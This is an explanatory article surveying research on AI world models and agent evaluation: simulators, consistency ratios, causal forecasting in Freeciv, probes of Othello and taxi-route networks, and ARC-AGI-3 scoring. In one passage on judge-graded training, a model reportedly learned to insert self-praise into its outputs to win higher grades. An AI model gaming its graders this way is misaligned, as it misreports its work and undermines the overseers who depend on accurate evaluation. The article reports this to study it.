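An agent that plans ahead needs a whole rollout, not one prediction. Suppose that each step is correct with probability $p$, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from one. The chance that all $n$ steps are correct is then

$$p^n$$

If errors are independent, a model that is right 99% of the time per step has a $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$ chance of getting through a hundred steps without a mistake. At 77%, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score in ALFWorld, the chance of getting through just ten is $0.77^{10} \approx 0.07$. A 90% chance over a hundred steps would require about 99.9% per step.

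Potapov's text task can be used to check the independence assumption. His plain transformer got 98.09% of individual messages right over eight moves. If errors were independent, it would get all eight right in $0.9809^8$, or 85.7%, of mazes, which is close to the actual 86.9%. However, Potapov showed the network the correct earlier messages at every step, so one error could not cause another. In a real rollout, the model has only its own earlier predictions to work from.

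Real rollouts can do better than $p^n$ for several reasons. Many errors don't matter, since a description with the wrong adjective can still lead the player to the right door. The fine-tuned model's 70.6% in TextWorld would leave a 3% chance of ten correct steps, yet when Li and colleagues replayed agents' moves from the simulated TextWorld in the real one, the moves completed the task 92% of the time on average. Errors can also cluster. A model that is always right on 77% of tasks and always wrong on the rest also averages 77% per step (if the tasks are equally long), but it gets 77% of its ten-step runs right instead of 7%. And if the agent can look at the real environment from time to time, the simulation can restart from what the agent observes.

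Models can also do worse than 77%. That figure was measured on real histories, so it doesn't measure how well the model would predict from a history that already contains a mistake. An agent may also take actions that the training data hardly covers. Li and colleagues trained one SciWorld simulator only on GPT-4o's runs, and it worked poorly for GPT-4o-mini because the weaker agent made moves that GPT-4o would not have made.

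World models that generate video have the same difficulty. *World Reasoning Arena* (2026), from a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, asks such models to carry out several rounds of instructions. One score starts from the quality of the first round and falls as later rounds drift away from it. The team found that errors built up over long rollouts in every model it tested, including its own model, PAN, which it ranked as the best balanced overall.

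*Dual Exam* (2026) paired GPT-5.6 Sol, which chose the actions, with the video generator Seedance 2.5, which produced what the agent saw next. The pair completed none of 150 tasks. In one, the agent had to pack a passport, medicine and a charger into a blue backpack. Partway through, the video replaced the backpack with a smaller blue pouch, and the agent kept packing. A run like this doesn't show how much of the failure was due to the agent and how much to the simulator, so the paper also tested the two separately. In the simulator test, world models had to simulate a fixed list of actions, and the best model that attempted all eight kinds of scenario scored 21.7 out of 100. All the models in that test produce images or video, so the score doesn't measure how well language models simulate in text.

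### Taking the plan into the real environment

If small errors are often harmless and occasionally fatal, it makes sense to measure whether plans survive them. Li and colleagues do this with the consistency ratio. An agent attempts a set of tasks in the real environment, and then attempts the same tasks in the simulated one. The researchers replay its simulated actions in the real environment and compare the success rates:

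$$\text{consistency ratio} = \frac{\text{success of the replayed actions}}{\text{success when acting in the real environment}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the agent loses nothing overall by working in the simulation. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B's ratio, averaged over seven agents, was 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld, 0.92 in TextWorld and 0.67 in WebShop.

The shop results show why the definition of the ratio matters. GPT-4o succeeded on 29.4% of tasks in the real WebShop and 17.4% in the simulated one, and its simulated actions succeeded 16.5% of the time when replayed in the real shop. The ratio is therefore 16.5/29.4, or 0.56. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* defines the ratio differently, as the share of successful simulated runs that also succeed in reality. Under that definition, the same figures allow a ratio as high as 0.95, so the simulation may have produced very few false successes. Its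 main fault was that the agent failed at simulated tasks that it could have done in the real shop. Li and colleagues attribute this to search results, which are too varied for the model to invent accurately. When they started the simulation from real search results, GPT-4o's ratio rose to nearly 1.

The ratio can also be high for an agent that nearly always fails. GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 7.7% of ALFWorld tasks in the real environment, in simulation and on replay, which gives a perfect ratio of 1.00. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) proposes a pairwise version of the ratio. Its larger criticism is that researchers train these simulators to reproduce text, when they should train them to preserve whatever makes the agent's next action sensible.

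Prompted models can appear to do well but score very badly on this measure. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an agent completed 93% of a set of ALFWorld tasks in the real environment and 97% in a simulation run by a prompted language model. Only 3% of the simulated runs worked when replayed in the real environment, giving a ratio of 0.032.

One of their examples shows how this can happen. The agent typed a "put" command to place a tissue box. ALFWorld doesn't support that command and would have done nothing, but the simulating model reported that the box was now in place. Its later output was consistent with that report, so the simulated task ended in success. Household tasks often involve putting something somewhere, so a single misunderstanding about commands could spoil a large share of the runs, and the resulting errors would not be independent from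 step to step.

### A simulator that keeps notes

Long and colleagues address this by having an agent do the simulating. Before the simulation starts, a language model goes through recordings of the real environment (40 successful runs for ALFWorld) and compiles a "worldbook" of the available commands, the facts worth tracking, rules that seem to hold, and the recorded examples that support them.

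During the simulation, the simulating agent looks up the entries relevant to the latest action, along with records of the current state and what has happened so far. It then proposes a response and a list of changes to the state. The surrounding software checks the changes against the worldbook before saving them. The separate record of the state matters because some actions have effects that don't appear in their output. Deleting a file usually prints nothing, but an attempt to read the file twenty commands later has to fail.

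In ALFWorld, the agent completed 88% of tasks in this simulation, fewer than in the prompted one, but 85% worked on replay, and the ratio rose from 0.032 to 0.914. In SciWorld, the ratio rose only from 0.529 to 0.706 on 40 tasks, so a simulator with notes is still far from reliable there.

The note-keeping simulator also had information that the prompted one lacked, so the comparison isn't only between two ways of thinking. The researchers separated the two effects on single-step predictions. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the simulator, the average score over seven environments was 69.5 for a plain prompt, 70.8 with the note-keeping software but no worldbook, 74.4 with the worldbook pasted into the prompt, and 75.9 with the full system. Most of the improvement came from information about the particular environment.

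### Grading predictions that nobody could get exactly right

Those single-step scores come from judges, because exact match doesn't work well in realistic software. No simulator can predict the process number that a computer will assign to a program, nor does it need to. AgentWorldBench, which Alibaba's Qwen team introduced in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), therefore divides the content of a response into three kinds. Anything that follows from the history, such as the contents of a file the agent has just written, must match exactly. Details already on the machine, such as the version of an installed program, only have to be plausible. Timestamps and process numbers only have to be in the right format and range.

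The test has 2,170 items from recordings of strong agents working in seven domains: tool calls, web search, the command line, software engineering, Android phones, web browsing and desktop computers. GPT-5.2 grades each prediction against the real response for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. The score is the average of the five grades on a scale of 0 to 100.

The Qwen team's own Qwen-AgentWorld-397B had the best overall score, 58.7, followed by GPT-5.4 at 58.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 57.8. That 0.4-point lead is very small, especially since the Qwen team also built the test. The scores are judges' grades, not percentages of correct predictions. The team tried three judges, which ranked the models in almost the same order, but some were consistently harsher than others, and GPT-5.2 was the strictest.

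Judges can also be fooled. When the Qwen team used a judge's grades as the reward in training, its model learned to add praise for itself to its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". The team countered this partly by adding automatic correctness checks that such praise can't affect.

Scores varied a lot by domain, with a best of 70.1 for tool calls and 68.5 for software engineering but only 37.8 for web search. To predict search results, a model has to know what is on the web, which it can't work out from how search engines behave. Factual accuracy was the weakest of the five grades under all three judges. So part of the shortfall comes from missing information rather than from failing to work out the consequences of an action.

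The team found some evidence of a general skill. After it trained a model to predict only the command line, the model's score rose from 52.0 to 63.5 in software engineering and from 20.2 to 32.0 in search. These gains appeared within the first ten training steps, so the model may partly have been learning to write answers the judge scores highly. In Long and colleagues' runs on four of the domains, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, with a plain prompt, scored within three points of GPT-5.4.

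### Forecasts, hidden facts and interventions

A model can predict well without knowing why things happen. Someone who has watched a pot for ten minutes can forecast the next minute by assuming it will go on as before, but that won't help her if somebody turns the burner down. *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests prediction and causal understanding separately. It uses Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations expand, trade and fight over hundreds of turns. The game engine records everything, including facts the players can't see, and the researchers can return to a saved position, change one thing and run the game again.

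The researchers gave eleven language models written reports from three points in a game and set three kinds of task. The first was forecasting, such as predicting a civilization's treasury or the chance that a city would fall. The second was inferring hidden facts, such as which civilizations were most aggressive or how fast cities grow in this particular world. In the third, the researchers described an edit to the game, such as a change to a treasury, and asked for new forecasts. They compared the change in a model's forecast with the difference between two runs of the game, one with the edit and one without.

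They score the size of an effect with a measure called capture. If $d$ is the true effect of an edit and $\hat d$ the predicted one, then over a set of cases

$$C = 1 - \frac{\sum |\hat d - d|}{\sum |d|}$$

A perfect prediction scores 1, and a prediction that the edit will do nothing scores 0. If an edit adds 10 units of production and a model predicts 25, the model has the direction right but scores $1 - 15/10 = -0.5$, which is worse than if it had predicted no change.

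The table gives results for the setting where models see reports on every civilization. The "expert" is GPT-5.6 Sol with tools and a manual on the game. The ceiling is an estimate of how well a predictor could do if it knew everything about the game except its future random events.

| Task | A score of 0 means | Best model | Expert | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting quantities | continuing the trend | 0.37 (GLM-5.3) | 0.37 | 0.68 |
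| Ranking hidden traits | chance | 0.23 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Inferring hidden rules | a baseline guess | 0.17 (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Direction of an edit's effect | chance | 0.33 (Claude Opus 5) | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Size of the effect (capture) | predicting no effect | −0.08 (Claude Opus 5) | 0.13 | 0.39 |

All eleven models beat the simple trend when forecasting quantities, but all had negative capture, nine of them below −0.3. GLM-5.3, the best forecaster, did no better than chance at ranking traits. Li, Yu and colleagues conclude that current models are "competent trend extrapolators but weak causal simulators".

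The models typically shifted their forecasts about as much for placebo edits, which had little or no relevance to the quantity being forecast, as for real ones. Perhaps they treat any change mentioned in a question as relevant. A planner with this habit would predict large consequences for every option it considered.

The expert, which was GPT-5.6 Sol with the manual and tools, had a capture of 0.13, compared with −0.60 for the same model alone, and it largely stopped reacting to placebos. The manual contained the game's rules and regularities from 447 other worlds. So the poor scores reflect ignorance of the researchers' modified version of Freeciv at least as much as an inability to reason about causes. This fits what Long and colleagues found with their worldbook. It offers less reassurance about how a model would cope with a world that has no manual, and even the expert stayed well below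 the ceiling.

Li, Yu and colleagues also tested whether better predictions lead to better decisions. They had four models advise another agent playing the game, and compared the results with those from plans the agent reviewed by itself. Advice from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 raised the civilization's score by 1.4 and 1.3 points on average. Advice from Kimi K3, a better forecaster than either, lowered it by 0.7. Four advisers are too few to establish a pattern, but individual cases suggest why forecasting skill might not be enough. In one, Opus corrected the agent's plan, which had treated a conditional risk of losing cities as a certainty. On Opus's advice, the agent spent its remaining gold on a single fortified defender, which saved two cities. In another, Sol recommended higher taxes to pay for defences against an attack that never came.

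## Checking whether a model's picture of a world is consistent

A program can get nearly every next step right without any model of the world it is predicting. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a variant of Connect Four in which two players drop disks into seven columns until every column is full. If each column has room for 1,000 disks, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a column is hardly ever full. The program would get almost full marks on a test that counts legal next moves.

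Checking single moves fails because two very different boards can allow the same moves for hundreds of turns. But the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about systems with finitely many states and fixed rules, implies that if two states really differ, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other. That sequence may be long, so Vafa and colleagues compare whole sequences of moves.

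### Two measures on a street with four junctions

In a simple example, a street runs from west to east through junctions A, B, C and D. A car starts every trip at A and moves one junction east (E) or west (W) at a time. It can only go east at A and only west at D, but it can go either way at B and C.

The first measure, sequence compression, checks whether a model allows the same continuations after different routes to the same place. The trips E and EWE both end at B, so the car has the same possible continuations after either one. The tester collects continuations that the model allows after the first trip and checks whether it also allows them after the second. The pair scores 1 if the model allows all of them and 0 if it rejects any.

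The second measure is sequence distinction, which is about routes that reach different places. The trips E and EE end at B and C. Both junctions allow E and W next, so a test of single moves can't separate them. Two moves can, because EE is possible from B but would run off the end of the street from C. Recall is the share of such differences that the model gets right:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{true distinguishing continuations that the model also treats as distinguishing}}{\text{all true distinguishing continuations}}$$

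(Precision is the reverse, the share of the model's own distinctions that are real.)

A model that always allows both directions treats all trips alike, so it scores 1 on compression. But it allows EE from both B and C, so its recall for that pair is 0. Another model counts eastward moves and ignores westward ones. It correctly separates E from EE, but after EWE it places the car at C instead of B. It then forbids EE, which it allowed after E, so its compression score for E and EWE is 0. If the tester had asked only for the next move after EWE, either direction would have been correct.

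*Agentic World Modeling* calls the first model's fault "state aliasing", in which distinct states collapse into one. A rollout from such a model can diverge from reality without any visible sign.

### Taxi directions in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues generated routes using the pick-up and drop-off points of real New York taxi rides and a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. There were three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths after random changes to street lengths (to imitate traffic), and random walks. They trained a separate transformer on each kind to predict the next compass direction. These transformers were small, with at most 1.5 billion weights, and were trained only on route directions.

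The networks were excellent by ordinary standards. The one trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of start and destination. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple program that reads a particular fact from a network's internal activity, in this case the car's current intersection.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Location found by probe | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
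|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk network's directions, adding a false street only when no real street could explain a route. The map had streets labelled northwest that headed east, and others that could only exist as flyovers. Scattered errors don't explain this, because when the researchers corrupted correct routes at the same error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real Manhattan.

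They then tested whether the network could recover from detours, as a driver who knew the city easily could. They sometimes replaced its chosen turn with another legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the shortest-path network's success rate fell from 99% to 69%. With a 10% chance, it completed fewer than one trip in ten.

The random-walk network, however, still completed 97% of its trips when detours replaced half its turns, so an incoherent map doesn't always ruin performance. The compression test is also severe, since a pair of routes fails if just one of thirty sampled continuations does. Among these three networks, the ability to handle detours was more closely related to distinction scores than to compression scores.

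Training data probably explains much of the difference. Efficient trips include no recoveries from wrong turns, whereas random walks cover many more places and routes. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for small networks trained to navigate grids. The network trained on foraging paths generalized best, getting 98.3% of next steps right on grids larger than any in its training data.

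### From orbits to forces

A model can consistently predict where things go without having an explanation for it. Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the geometry of ellipses without a law of gravity. Newton's law then explained the ellipses and much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits had made the same advance. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the coordinates of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 (1 is the maximum).

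The inductive bias probe gives the trained network a little data from a new task and tests how it fills in the rest. The correct answers depend only on the true state, which here means the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A network that organizes orbits by those quantities should give similar answers for similar states. This one often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones.

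In a more concrete version, the researchers trained the network further to output the strength of the gravitational force, which Newton's law gives as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

They then had software search for the formula that best fitted the network's outputs. For five samples of solar systems, it found five different formulas, all wrong. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which leaves out distance. When they repeated the search on a very simple predictor that had been given the true state, the software found Newton's law every time.

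That comparison puts the network at a disadvantage, because the simple predictor received both masses in the formula, while the coordinates contain almost no information about one of them. A planet much lighter than its star follows practically the same orbit whatever its mass. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the network two correct forces from each test orbit, which leaves only distance to vary. The missing mass is not the whole explanation, though, because the search still returned a wrong law when they trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose motions do reveal both.

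However, nothing in the original training required a concept of force, because Kepler's geometry is enough to predict every orbit in the data. The experiment shows that a network can predict very accurately without learning the deeper law, but not that this network lacked a usable model of orbits. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, says the reason for the failure remains unclear. One clue is that another group had already recovered Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data, using a network with his laws of motion built in.

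Vafa and colleagues also gave a small version of the force task to three general-purpose models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model saw 450 positions from each of five solar systems, with the correct force for ten of them. The prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces. Most of each model's estimates for the remaining positions were poor. This is weak evidence about current models, because the test covered only five solar systems and these models are older than those Li, Yu and colleagues tested on Freeciv.

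### The board inside Othello networks

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Othello, a game in which two players place pieces on an eight-by-eight board and flip each other's. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small GPT-style network only on lists of moves, without ever showing it a board. A probe could still identify from the network's internal activity which squares were empty and which colour held each of the others. Editing that activity to represent a different board could, in some situations, change the network's moves to match. The edits matter because a probe alone shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it.

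The first probes had to be fairly complicated because they looked for black and white tiles. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains that the network instead records whether each tile belongs to the player to move or to the opponent. A linear probe was enough to detect that distinction, and researchers could use it to steer the network by simple vector arithmetic. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, after training them on Othello. They recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy without using labelled boards.

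These results are more consistent with the Manhattan ones than they seem. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues applied their two measures to two of the original Othello networks. The one trained on computer-generated games scored 0.98 for compression and 1.00 for distinction recall, while the one trained on championship games scored 0.00 and 0.27. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the moves with random legal ones, the first network finished 97% of its games without an illegal move and the second only 5%. As with the taxi routes, training on expert behaviour worked poorly, perhaps because experts avoid most of the positions a model would need to see.

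In their 2025 inductive bias experiments, Vafa and colleagues trained networks on Othello moves and then had them write out the board. The boards often contained mistakes, but the legal moves on the mistaken board frequently matched the real ones exactly. The researchers wrote that the network had recovered "enough of" the board to choose a legal move. But their transformer had learned more than which moves were legal. After further training to judge which colour had more tiles, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a similar network that had never been trained to predict moves.

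Part of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. *MetaOthello* (2026) distinguishes an internal record of the current state from a model of how the state changes, and researchers have used the term for both. The Othello probes are evidence of the record. An agent needs both to plan, but a network can have a good record of the state and a poor model of how it changes. In one taxi network, a probe could find the car's location in 91% of cases, but the network scored only 0.10 on compression.

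### Tests on general-purpose language models

The compression and distinction measures are difficult to run on commercial models because companies don't always reveal output probabilities. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues used prompts instead. They gave the model clues about where three people were sitting in three seats, such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1", and asked whether a further statement could be true. Two sets of clues that leave the same seatings possible should allow the same further statements. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one seating, but it passed the compression test in only 21% of cases. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

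Newer tests measure consistency using mazes and maps. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (Das and Dube, 2026) gave mazes to Gemini-2.5-Flash, GPT-5-mini, Claude-Haiku-4.5 and DeepSeek-Chat, most of which were their makers' smaller, cheaper models. The models' written reasoning covered 96–99% of the relevant content, but they did not use it consistently when calculating distances and seemed to treat each question separately. *Thinking on Maps* (2025), which had agents explore a map bit by bit, found that using a larger or newer model was not enough to fix map-based reasoning, and that how an agent stored its spatial experience mattered.

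The case studies in *Dual Exam*, whose agents included the much stronger GPT-6 Astra, contain routes that end at a sensible destination but use connections that don't exist, like the impossible streets of Manhattan. These cases are illustrations and don't show how often this happens.

*Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models with a rule that any consistent set of beliefs must obey, the law of total probability:

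$$P(A) = \sum_z P(A \mid z)\,P(z)$$

Suppose a model puts the chance of snow at 20%, and the chance of a late train at 90% if it snows and 10% if it doesn't. Those numbers imply a 26% chance of a late train ($0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1$). If the model answers 50% when asked directly, at least one of its numbers is wrong. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold among the seven models. Persistent incoherence was limited to particular questions, was associated with inaccurate answers, and was unrelated to how long the model reasoned. The last finding suggests that longer reasoning alone won't fix these inconsistencies.

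*Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence in the models' favour. The researchers found that models with more than about ten billion weights could infer relationships that nobody had stated, even between things with made-up names. By altering a small set of internal values, they implanted "false memories" that changed the models' answers in predictable ways. But the models mostly stored relationships as links between pairs and combined them when a question required it, instead of placing everything in one coordinate system. This is like knowing which bus stops are next to each other without having a map of the network. A model can answer correctly this way, but it has to combine the right links for each answer, which may be why its consistency varies.

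*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports less favourable results. Its probes recovered spatial quantities only partially, with a best $R^2$ of about 0.4, and the features that mattered for one kind of spatial task overlapped little with those that mattered for another. Its interventions used a model with 7 billion weights, which is smaller than the size at which Qin and colleagues saw the ability appear, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

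### What success at long tasks implies

Although a system can do impressive things with an incoherent model, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a certain level of performance rules this out, under the following assumptions. The environment has finitely many states, every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities never change. The agent sees the whole state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. Its goals can consist of up to $n$ sub-goals in order, or either-or choices between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent must succeed at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent.

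The proof shows how to extract the transition probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a stove burner lights on 70% of presses. The agent has to press it ten times, turning it off in between, and must commit in advance to either the goal that the burner lights at most $r$ times or the goal that it lights more than $r$ times. When $r$ is 6, "more than six" is better, with a 65% chance. When $r$ is 7, "at most seven" is better, with a 62% chance. A perfect agent therefore switches from "more than" to "at most" when $r$ reaches 7, and an observer who knows nothing about the burner can conclude that it lights on roughly 65% to 74% of presses. More presses narrow the range. By repeating this for every state, action and outcome, the observer can work out the whole transition function without looking inside the agent.

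For an imperfect agent, the switch comes less precisely. If $P$ is the true probability of a transition and $\hat P$ the estimate, then

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with probability 0.5, the error is at most 0.07 if the agent is perfect at goals with 101 sub-goals. The same bound holds for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one at goals with 1,001 sub-goals. So even an agent that usually fails must contain a good model if it succeeds this often at long enough goals. The bound is much less informative for rare events. For a transition with probability 0.01, the error for a perfect agent at 101 sub-goals can be as high as 0.014, which is more than the probability itself, so the agent could behave as if a one-in-a-hundred accident never happened.

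When $n$ is 1, the right-hand side is infinite, so the theorem gives no information. Richens and colleagues prove separately that no other method could do better in this case. An agent that only cares about the next step needs to know which action is best, not how likely each one is to work. If two buttons always have identical odds of working, an agent that presses the left one every time is optimal whatever those odds are, so nobody can deduce them from its behaviour.

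In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The researchers still recovered a fairly accurate model because the agent's average performance on long goals was good enough. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to agents that choose partly at random, though with a worse estimate, and to environments that the agent sees only in part. In the second case, if every state looks the same to the agent, it may be impossible to infer the transition probabilities from its choices.

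The theorem assumes that an agent succeeds across a whole family of goals in one environment, including peculiar ones such as making a burner light at most seven times out of ten. Completing a long software project is not enough for a language model to meet that condition. A benchmark usually samples a few natural goals, and nobody knows how well the best possible agent would do on them. In a city where every turn has a definite result, $P$ is always 0 or 1 and the bound is zero, so an agent that met the theorem's conditions would contain a perfect map. The shortest-path taxi network did not meet them, because it could make only one kind of long trip.

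Even when the theorem applies, it shows only that the agent's behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct the environment, not that the agent uses that information to plan. If the agent is a language model with a harness, notes and a manual, the theorem applies to the whole combination, so much of the information could be in the manual.

Success at long tasks is therefore better evidence of a world model when testers vary the goals within one environment than when they only lengthen the same kind of task. A model that keeps succeeding at unusual goals and after forced detours probably has the common transitions right. If it has a common transition badly wrong, some long goal must expose the error in an environment that meets the assumptions.

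## Games in which the goal must be discovered

ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent in a game it has never seen, where it has to find out what the controls do, work out what counts as winning, and then win. The agent's score depends on how few moves all of this takes.

### What the player sees

Each game is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player gets some combination of five keys, an undo key and the ability to click on any cell, so a game with clicking offers at least 4,096 actions each turn. Nothing changes until the player acts. The designers left out words, numbers, recognizable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They allowed only what psychologists call core knowledge: objects persist and collide, shapes can be symmetrical or enclose one another, things fall and bounce, and some things act on purpose.

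Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, describe an early version of one game, LS20. On the first level, the player moves around the board to find an object that changes the shape of a key. The exit opens only when the shape is right. The second level adds pellets that refill a limited supply of steps. On the third, the key also has a colour, and by the eighth the player can see only part of the board. No text explains these rules. The model's prompt reads, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the only sign of success is that the next level begins.

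The foundation lists four abilities that the games require, and LS20 uses all of them. Exploration means trying the controls and touching objects to see what happens. Modelling means turning the results into rules that predict what will happen next. Goal-setting means realizing that the agent has to reach the exit with a key that matches it. Planning and execution means finding a route that changes the key and gets to the exit before the steps run out, and revising the route if something unexpected happens. The score doesn't separate these abilities, so an agent that never tries the right action can get zero, and so can one that understands the whole game but plans badly.

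### Screening the games

The designers wanted every game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. To compare two of their own games, they checked whether one program could solve both in at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. For example, if each solution took 300 lines, a joint program of 300 lines or fewer would suggest that the games share too much logic.

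This check doesn't detect similarities to games outside the set, and players do find some. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) reports on a study of people and models playing the public games. One model compared a game to peg solitaire, and another interpreted a game through the electronic puzzle Lights Out. People made comparisons with things outside the game in about a quarter of their runs, and models in about a fifth. So although the games are new, parts of them are familiar to anyone who knows a lot of puzzles.

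To make sure that people could solve the games, the foundation brought 486 members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco, where they made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Participants earned a fee for the session and $5 for each game they finished. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes. A game that too few people finished went back to its developer, who could watch replays to see where players got stuck.

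The designers also had programs play at random for up to a million steps, and required that no level after the first be won this way. They then mapped levels as graphs, with a node for each state and an arrow for each action, to estimate a random player's chance of winning, which they limited to 1 in 10,000. First levels serve as tutorials and can be easier to win by luck. The chance on LS20's first level is 1 in 355.

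### Turning moves into a score

For each level, the designers rank the people who finished it by the number of actions they used and take the upper median, which is the third-best of four or five people. This is the human baseline $h$. If the agent finishes the level in $a$ actions, its score for the level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Because of the square, an agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A level that the agent doesn't finish scores 0. Later levels count for more, with level $l$ having weight $l$. If a game has $n$ levels and the agent finishes the first $k$, its score for the game is

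$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

The final result is the average of $E$ over all the games. Here is an example with invented numbers for a game with five levels:

| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.15² = 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1² = 1.00 | 2.00 |
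| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.5² = 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.8² = 0.64 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | did not finish | 0 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 6.63 and the weights to 15, so the agent scores 44%. The first term in the formula caps the score at the weighted share of levels finished, which is 10/15, or 67%. The cap doesn't change this agent's score. But if an agent used far fewer actions than people on the first four levels and failed the fifth, the cap would lower its score from 88% to 67%.

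In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation describes the maximum for a level as 115%, but its formula squares 1.15, which gives 132%. This changes the result in the example by only about one point.

The rule for stopping slow agents could matter more. To save money, the foundation stops an agent that has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible, because a level finished that slowly would earn only 4%. But levels come in order, so an agent stopped on the first level never reaches the others. Suppose an agent needs 60 actions to understand a first level with a baseline of 10, and would then match the baseline on the remaining four. The foundation would stop it after 50 actions, so it would score 0 for the game instead of 94%.

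A score of 100% is also well above what an ordinary person gets. People who failed a level don't count towards its baseline, and the square heavily penalizes anyone slower than the median of those who finished. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but an average well below 100% is unsurprising given the scoring rules.

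### Why the designers moved on from static puzzles

Each puzzle in the foundation's earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. On average, a puzzle takes a person about 30 seconds in ARC-AGI-1 and five minutes in ARC-AGI-2. The puzzles give all the evidence from the start and the task is always the same, so they can't test whether a system can look for evidence or work out what to aim for.

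The puzzles also no longer distinguish between the leading models. ARC Prize's *Results*, a running table of scores, lists many models at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

The organizers had tried to prevent contamination by keeping puzzles secret. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), they report top scores only on unpublished sets. But the secret puzzles resembled the public ones, so models could prepare for them by practicing on large numbers of generated puzzles, which the foundation suspects happened.

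Gemini 3 Deep Think used the ARC colour code without being prompted. This is stronger evidence that it had seen ARC puzzles than that it had practised on generated ones. ARC-AGI-2 has about ten public puzzles for every private one, and a model could have learned the colours just by reading the public ones. The 2025 contest is better evidence that practice on generated puzzles works. NVIDIA's team won with 24% on ARC-AGI-2, using a model with only 4 billion weights that it had trained on generated puzzles and trained further during the test.

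ARC-AGI-3 reverses this balance and makes the private games less like the public ones, but a developer could still generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them. The foundation says it tries to discount such gains on its official leaderboard, but it can't inspect training data that companies keep secret.

### Winning by search alone

In the summer of 2025, before the full launch, the foundation ran a contest with three public games and three secret ones. The best entry that used a language model had GPT-4.1 write Python code to play, and it finished five levels of the secret games. A program that acted at random finished six when Rudakov and colleagues gave it about the same number of actions.

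Rudakov and colleagues entered a program that doesn't learn. It divides each picture into patches of a single colour, ignores whatever looks like a status bar, and ranks the patches by how much they look like buttons. It then builds a graph in which each node is a distinct picture and each arrow is an action that led from one picture to another. At every turn, it tries an untested action of the highest rank. If the current picture has none left, it takes the shortest known route to a picture that does. When no such picture remains, it moves on to actions of the next rank.

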